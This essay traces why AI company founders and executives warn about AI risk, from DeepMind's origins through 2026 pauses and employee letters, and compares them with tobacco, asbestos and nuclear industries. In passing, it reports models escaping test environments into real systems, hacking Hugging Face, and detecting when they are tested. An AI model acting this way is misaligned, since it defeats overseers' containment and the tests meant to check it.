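Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might both avert disaster and bring an age of prosperity. Two years later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to try to build AI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started, Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered germ.

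Yudkowsky helped DeepMind raise money by introducing its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made Google agree to set up an ethics board, but Google never published the members' names.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he told Elon Musk by email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public years later, after Musk sued him.

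Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit that would publish its work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race could leave too little time for safety, and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. But Altman had proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, even though the founders of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, already worried about safety. The promise would be hard to trigger, because OpenAI's leaders would have to trust a rival more than they had trusted DeepMind.

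In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing, but the history supports his claim. Yudkowsky had persuaded clever, ambitious people that superhuman AI was possible and would matter more than anything else, and some of them concluded that they should build it.

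At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He was not convinced that OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety, according to a quotation on the website Frontier Voices. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company wrote that it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". It argued that some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers needed to study those models and somebody had to pay to build them.

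Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up competition in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Anthropic joined the competition by putting Claude on sale the following March, about a year after training it.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to continue a piece of text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a fluent news story on the tenth try. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to fake news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse.

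OpenAI therefore published a paper and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the numbers set during training. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data and code. The researchers called this an experiment and said they were "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent master's graduates of Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. Anyone could therefore download a similar model during the last few months of OpenAI's nine-month delay. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

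The warning about GPT-2 itself held up poorly. The general worry was sounder, since people later used better models to put large amounts of machine-written spam on the internet. Amodei had helped to lead the research, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had explained the decision to journalists. Both later co-founded Anthropic. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet instead of publishing the model. This let the company cut off abusers and also earn revenue.

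### A pause without the companies

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

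Musk signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI methods, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Few of the signatories had a model to withhold, and none withheld one. In April Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI was therefore doing some of what the letter asked without having agreed to it. Google announced in May that it was already training Gemini, its next big model. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it in July.

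In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

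A year later Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Many people who left AI companies over safety in these years went to another AI company, so they remained promoters.

### Claude Mythos

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, that it would never train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Frontier Voices reprints a remark to TIME by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, that it made little sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two months later the company kept its best model off the market.

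The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic announced in April that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals or hostile governments could use such a model to break into those systems. Anthropic therefore created a scheme called Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own products first.

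Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reports that in the scheme's first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The defenders' main problem was then fixing them fast enough. Anthropic had better grounds for holding back Mythos than OpenAI had for GPT-2. A software company can check whether a reported flaw is real, whereas OpenAI in 2019 was guessing what strangers might do with fluent text.

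But by July the US government had made Anthropic suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks under export controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and forced OpenAI to delay its full release. Withholding a model gives defenders a head start only until rivals catch up, which here took a few months.

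### Anthropic describes AI that builds AI

In May 2026 Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 June he and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic. It is about what they call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a better one with no human help. Good made this argument in the 1960s, but Favaro and Clark had measurements from inside a company that was trying to automate its own work.

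In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up a small AI training program. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

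Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong path and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark cautioned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain, and that full self-improvement had not happened and might never happen. They feared that if it did, small faults in today's models could grow as each model built the next, until people lost control. The figures could also help sell Claude, because a customer who reads that it does most of Anthropic's programming may well want to buy it.

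Their request was heavily qualified. They wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced work if necessary. Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. They conceded that one company could pause immediately alone, but thought this would mostly change who was in front.

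### What the executives and their staff wanted

By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all asked in writing for regulation. Amodei wanted the government to treat advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory technical testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's. In a Financial Times article, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

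*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, appeared at the end of July and had 1,224 signatures a day later. Amodei signed it and both companies endorsed it, so it was less of a revolt than the phrase "open letter from employees" suggests. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

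In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The percentages are approximate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn, but most employees clearly did not sign. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names.

The signatories all wanted the means to slow down but disagreed about whether to use them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and thought companies had to slow down together to survive. Another OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

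Nate Soares, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, thought the statement was far too soft. He objected that it opens with a "dramatically better future" that is "not guaranteed". He said engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately vague, and that some people who signed it would not have signed anything stronger. He is probably right, but that also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many employees expect a catastrophe.

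### OpenAI stops some of its training

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be capable of cyberattacks at a level classed as critical under the company's own rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company also introduced closer monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checked. OpenAI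 expected staff to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" without giving figures. Its pause was short and covered only part of its work, but it did not wait for its rivals to agree to pause too. The previous Friday, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also stopped some of its training by 2 September. In June, Favaro and Clark had thought a pause by one company would achieve little. The two companies paused within weeks of each other, without a treaty, because they were worried about their own models.

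### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it might "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people chose sensible-sounding words for the press but were more frightened in private. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

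Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI, he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what would happen later, because a company that has to race has to "cut corners". He thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. He also said that models now routinely detected when researchers were testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He was making a prediction about his employers based on inside experience and had exposed no particular wrongdoing, though Axios called him a whistleblower.

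Evan Hubinger's reply was more surprising, because he still worked at Anthropic. He leads its alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three, and notes that nobody was describing an imminent threat from existing models.

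Coxon wanted a pause in development and asked other employees to reconsider their work. In the replies Axios quotes, Hubinger and Marks confirmed the danger but proposed nothing. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check. His statement that there was no plan is better evidence, since producing one was his job.

Four days later Amodei published the essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Amodei had already said everything that Coxon said about the danger. But Coxon had said it plainly to a vast audience, and he had walked out, which made it harder for the executives to go on as they were.

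### At the Security Council

On 23 September Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council in New York, and Amodei spoke by video. Altman said the two main dangers were that people would lose control of the future to AI and that AI would concentrate power in too few hands. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he asked for common testing standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments and experts, but he did not ask for a pause.

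Altman's test for training a model is stricter than anything in the employees' statement. If Hubinger was right that Anthropic, his company, had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, then Anthropic could not pass Altman's test for training one. Altman did not say who would judge whether a company's case was strong enough.

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and in the next sentence said Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. Both men promised to slow down when they had to. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the past week. A company can release a finished model while it slows the training of the next one, so the releases don't prove bad faith. But they do show that a promise to slow down commits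 a company to little when it has no date or number attached.

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, so the executives were unlikely to get the standards they wanted soon. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and others. They also said they wanted independent auditors if the government would not regulate.

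### Models that nobody outside has seen

In November Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The models were secret, so outsiders couldn't check the employees' claims.

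In 2019 OpenAI worried about what the public might do with GPT-2, and withholding the model addressed that concern. The employees who spoke to Mills were afraid of what a model might do inside the company before its release. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

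## Do promoters usually give the loudest warnings?

People who write about inventors' warnings often cite the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and AI because promoters warned about all four. A list chosen that way can't show how often promoters warn. To measure that, a researcher would have to list dangerous technologies without knowing who had warned about each one, and then look that up.

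A cruder check is to look for promoters who denied the dangers. Such cases are easy to find but also hand-picked, since historians and lawyers study tobacco and asbestos companies largely because those companies misled people. Together the two lists show that promoters sometimes warn and sometimes deny, but not which they do more often.

### Industries that denied the harm

Doctors and statisticians raised the alarm about cigarettes. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in a 1939 paper, and a medical article confirmed the link in 1950. In Britain, lung cancer among men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945. In 1947, Sir Ernest Kennaway published a study of post-mortem certificates that pointed to cigarettes. According to *Medicine and the Public*, the study carried little weight because people did not yet accept statistical correlations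 as an explanation.

In January 1954 the American tobacco companies ran a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", saying they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill had convinced the companies' heads that paying for science that sowed doubt was better than shunning science. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, who described tobacco as two industries, one that sells cigarettes and one that works full-time to "foster doubt about criticisms of tobacco products".

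Sugar companies had started earlier, founding a research body in 1943 to support their position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. The US National Cancer Institute later assumed that tobacco companies wanted a less hazardous cigarette and invited them to help plan one.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, after Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the compound in front of reporters, although he had needed a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning himself. At a government conference in May 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist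 Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public. An industry representative called the additive "an apparent gift of God", and it stayed on sale in the United States for another seventy years.

In 1930 a British factory inspector reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers he examined had scarred lungs. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to the lawyer for a rival firm, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed. Their letters became public in the 1970s, when sick workers sued.

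Some scientists at fossil fuel companies gave early warnings about climate change, but in private. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told its management that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. An internal briefing in 1982 mentioned "potentially catastrophic events", such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet. The most memorable public warning came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist, who told the Senate in June 1988 that warming had begun. The following year oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent the 1990s disputing the science and opposing limits on emissions.

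Nuclear power is an awkward case because it grew out of the same physics as the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the atomic scientists had campaigned for in 1946, had to both promote and regulate reactors. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When its experts revised the study in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, they estimated up to 45,000 deaths, and the commission did not release the revision until 1973. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at one of the commission's laboratories, calculated that the permitted dose of radiation could cause about 16,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. The commission attacked their work, and both men lost staff or funding. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave promotion and regulation to separate agencies.

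### The split among AI executives

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expected AI's promoters to behave like the tobacco and oil companies. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argued that people whose careers and shares depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI might be unsafe. He had some evidence. In 2009 a panel of experts convened by the field's main professional society doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and attributed the more radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". Yampolskiy also reports that when a paper discussed how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers out of concern for the field's funding.

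By September 2026 he was about half right. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the executives were divided over Amodei's call for a slowdown. The table shows their positions at the time alongside what they have said about extinction or loss of control.

| Executive | Extinction or loss of control | Slowdown, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
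| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Warns of it | For |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Warns of it | For |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Warns of it | For |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 statement | For |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Calls control "an immense challenge" | In between |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Said in 2023 that he was not worried | In between |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Called the fear "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 | Against |
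| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Calls it "complete nonsense" | Against |

Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has been the bluntest. He told CBS News in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and said the people making them must have "ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, reports that Huang wants governments to regulate actual harm rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm". President Trump agreed, and phoned Huang during a presentation to say AI doomerism was a hoax.

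Huang calls AI safety "paramount", and on 28 September Nvidia launched software and hardware meant to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority. One of its vice-presidents said the system could have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking the AI company Hugging Face that summer. As Hong points out, Nvidia sells more chips if development continues at full speed, but it would also sell chips for defending against rogue agents.

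Zuckerberg argued that customers would keep AI safe, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes him as siding with Huang against Amodei. Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that a customer would notice, but it hardly applies to a model that behaves well for customers and badly in a company's own laboratory, where that summer's hacks began.

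Zuckerberg has long held this view. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers, partly because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, contrasts him with Altman and Amodei, who voiced their worries publicly in the 2010s.

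Other heads of large technology companies have mostly been reassuring or quiet. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive, told shareholders in 2024 that AI's benefits would be astonishing and did not mention extinction. Apple's Tim Cook was asked about extinction on television in 2023 and called for regulation without answering the question. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded that year that humanity might lose control of what it was building.

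The warners and deniers don't divide neatly between companies founded to build advanced AI and companies that sell something else. Meta doesn't fit that division, because by October 2026 its newest model was among the most capable. People within the same company also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement two weeks before Nadella's remark that he wasn't worried appeared in print, and Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' call for ways to slow down. Support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, is another partial dividing line. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that supporters of these models were much less keen on a slowdown than the Western companies at the frontier.

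Executives' positions also change. Altman, who had warned about AI in 2015, said in late 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, but three years later he was warning the Security Council. Both camps signed the same voluntary White House commitment on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. They promised independent audits and "robust internal controls", which a company could do whether or not its head expected a catastrophe.

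In late November, EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, agreed that humans should keep authority over society's future. They disagreed about whether people might give up that authority or find it impossible to use.

### Earliest, most numerous, loudest

Promoters were rarely the earliest to warn. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines would rule people, and proposed destroying them all. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs nineteen years before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. An Associated Press report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles starts its history of the AI warnings with Turing and Wiener, mathematicians who had worked on the machines. Of the four familiar cases, nanotechnology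 is the clearest in which the chief promoter also warned first, perhaps because hardly anyone else was thinking about assemblers.

Warnings about the AI already in use came from researchers little known outside their field. Safiya Noble, an American academic, searched Google for "Black girls" while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces, got pages of racist pornography, and published a book on the subject in 2018. Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white Halloween mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found that they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of white men. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) tells their stories alongside that of Geoffrey Hinton, whose warning made the front page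 of the New York Times five years after that research.

Gebru was an insider for much of this time. She worked at Microsoft during the face study, and by 2020 she was helping to lead Google's AI ethics team. There she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models such as GPT-2, two years before ChatGPT. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and after an argument it forced her out, though Google maintains that she resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees signed a petition supporting her within two weeks. Gebru did get public attention, but much of it went to how Google had treated her.

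In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and found 74. Three readers sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk such as extinction, a short-term risk such as biased policing, or no risk at all. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, people in industry wrote one, and the two groups wrote two together. None of the 11 were by computer scientists, and one mathematician wrote four. Academics also wrote 14 of the 31 pieces on short-term risks, more than any other group.

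The sample is small, and Sweden had no equivalent of OpenAI whose chief executive might have written in. But even in a country with many AI executives, worried professors would probably outnumber them. *Setting the AI Agenda* suggests that promoters are not the largest group giving warnings, at least in a newspaper's opinion pages.

"Loudest" is a fair description of promoters' warnings, in large part because of how journalists cover them. Readers expect a critic to find fault with a product and a salesman to praise it, so neither makes much of a story. An inventor who fears the invention is surprising, seems to know the subject, and appears to be speaking against their own interests. The Times headline on Hinton's interview mentioned the AI "He Helped Create", and when Bill Joy warned about nanotechnology in 2000, Markoff's report presented him as breaking ranks with his industry. Jacob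 Coxon was almost unknown until he resigned from Anthropic, when his posts reached a vast audience overnight.

This also works in reverse. By autumn 2026, so many AI executives had said they were afraid that Fortune could treat Huang's lack of fear as news. Companies can also pay to be widely heard, as the tobacco companies did when they bought space in more than 400 newspapers for their "Frank Statement".

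### When promoters warn

Four conditions seem to make promoters more likely to warn: the harm is catastrophic but still to come, nobody is likely to sue them soon, the technology is not yet a settled business with sales to protect, and its makers are scientists with a public reputation. The table shows whether each condition held in nine cases, though several entries are debatable.

| Case | Future catastrophe | Liability remote | No settled business | Well-known scientists | What promoters did |
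|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many warned |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Warned |
| Nanotechnology, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Warned |
| AI, 2023–26 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Some | Split |
| Nuclear power, 1960s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Played it down |
| Fossil fuels, 1990s | Yes | Yes | No | No | Denied |
| Leaded petrol, 1924 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Denied |
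| Asbestos, 1935 | No | No | No | No | Hid it |
| Tobacco, 1954 | No | No | No | No | Denied |

**A future catastrophe.** This condition fits the cases best. Whenever promoters led the alarm, they were warning about something that had not happened yet. With the bomb, it was a much bigger war than the one that had just ended. None of these industries led the alarm about illness it was already causing among its customers or workers. But a distant catastrophe is not enough to make promoters raise the alarm, since the oil companies had one to warn about and disputed it.

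**Remote liability.** The oil companies are a counterexample here too, because they faced no serious climate lawsuits in the 1990s and still denied the problem. At Asilomar, lawyers frightened the biologists by explaining who might sue them, but the biologists had published their warning seven months earlier. Zuckerberg says AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm, yet Altman and Amodei, who run two of those companies, still issue warnings.

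Midgley washed his hands in leaded petrol less than two years after it went on sale, so a young business can deny harm as firmly as an old one. OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions to the business condition in the opposite direction. They have customers, investors and products to protect, yet their chief executives still warn. Both men were already worried before they had anything to sell, so the condition may matter more for when people start to warn than for whether they continue.

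Scientific reputation is the weakest of the four. Drexler had little reputation in 1986, and neither Altman nor Musk is a scientist. Midgley was a prize-winning chemist. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for the same work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, but LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, dismisses the idea.

Nuclear power is the hardest case to explain because it met all four conditions, yet the commission shelved its own estimate. The feared accident had not happened, and a 1957 law limited what the industry would have to pay if it did. Utilities were only starting to order large reactors, and Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971. The four conditions therefore do not guarantee a warning. They were also drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known, so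 they would need to predict some new cases correctly before anyone should rely on them.

The nuclear power and oil cases suggest a fifth condition: worried people can speak without their employer's permission. Black gave his warning to Exxon's management, and the company decided what the public would hear. Gofman and Tamplin went public and suffered professionally for it, as Gebru did at Google fifty years later. Drexler had no employer who could object in 1986, and Amodei runs his own company.

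## Why would people build a technology they fear?

Dario Amodei can warn about AI without asking anyone's permission because he runs Anthropic, but that does not explain why he founded it. Most people who thought a product might kill everyone would not want to help make it. Shane Legg and Sam Altman both wrote about the danger before they founded their companies, so it is hard to believe that everyone who voices this fear is faking it. If Legg and Altman meant what they wrote, they must have had some other reason to go ahead.

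### Hope and fear from the same belief

One explanation is that people both promote and fear a technology because they think it will be powerful, not because either attitude causes the other. Someone who expects AI to change everything has reason to spend a career on it and to worry about it. People who expect it to achieve little have no reason to do either.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 researchers expect a technology to become very powerful. Half of these 100 promote it, and half of the promoters and half of the non-promoters fear it. Of the other 900, 5% promote it and 2% fear it, and promoters are again no more likely to be afraid than non-promoters.

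| Group | Researchers | Promote it | Fear it | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect great power | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Do not expect it | 900 | 45 | 18 | about 1 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 95 | 68 | about 26 |

About 26 of the 95 promoters (27%) fear the technology, compared with about 42 of the 905 non-promoters (5%). Promoters are almost six times as likely to be afraid, although promoting makes no difference to fear within either group. Frightened non-promoters still outnumber frightened promoters because there are far more non-promoters. Similarly, academics wrote far more of the warnings about long-term risk in the Swedish newspapers than people in industry did.

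If this explanation is right, researchers who expect a lot from AI should be both keener on it and more afraid of it than doubters, who should mostly complain about hype. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found roughly this pattern. It analysed 4,260 replies, from the summer of 2024, to a survey emailed to nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers. Just over half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. About 5% of them named existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) or the problem of controlling AI as their biggest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the biggest worry for 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those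 who agreed.

The survey only loosely supports this explanation, however. People can think AGI is inevitable without expecting it to be especially powerful. The believers also worried more about privacy, which has little to do with superhuman machines, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The survey also does not show that the same people both wanted speed and were afraid.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many AI researchers feel both hope and fear about AI. The survey, conducted in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an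 extremely good outcome.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities because it treats them as able to foresee the future. The question also affects how frightened people look, because anyone asked for the probability of extinction has to think about extinction. Only 3% of respondents mentioned it when asked what one thing worried them most. A researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fake news.

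Field's (2025) survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to see AI as a tool, to think that people exaggerated the risks, and to believe that someone could always switch it off. Their agreement with that last claim averaged 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. Safety researchers were the most worried and also the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. In this survey, then, fear accompanied the expectation of powerful AI rather than the desire to have it soon. The survey reached only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so their averages are rough.

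In the invented example, Field's finding would mean the promoters among the 100 believers were less likely to be afraid than the other believers. Suppose 50 believers are still afraid, but only 10 of them are promoters instead of 25. The overall gap then shrinks, with 11% of promoters afraid compared with 6% of non-promoters. If only five are promoters, the gap disappears.

How much people fear a technology depends partly on whether they think they can control it. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg expect a great deal from AI and trust companies to keep it safe, so they can promote it without much fear. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also expect a great deal from it, but are less sure that companies can control it.

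Outside AI, Bill Joy's case shows how hope and fear can depend on the same belief. He lost interest in nanotechnology when he thought it might not work, and became afraid of it when it began to look practical. This explanation fits Paul Berg less well, since an accident with a gut bacterium could have been dangerous even if recombinant DNA had turned out to have no important uses.

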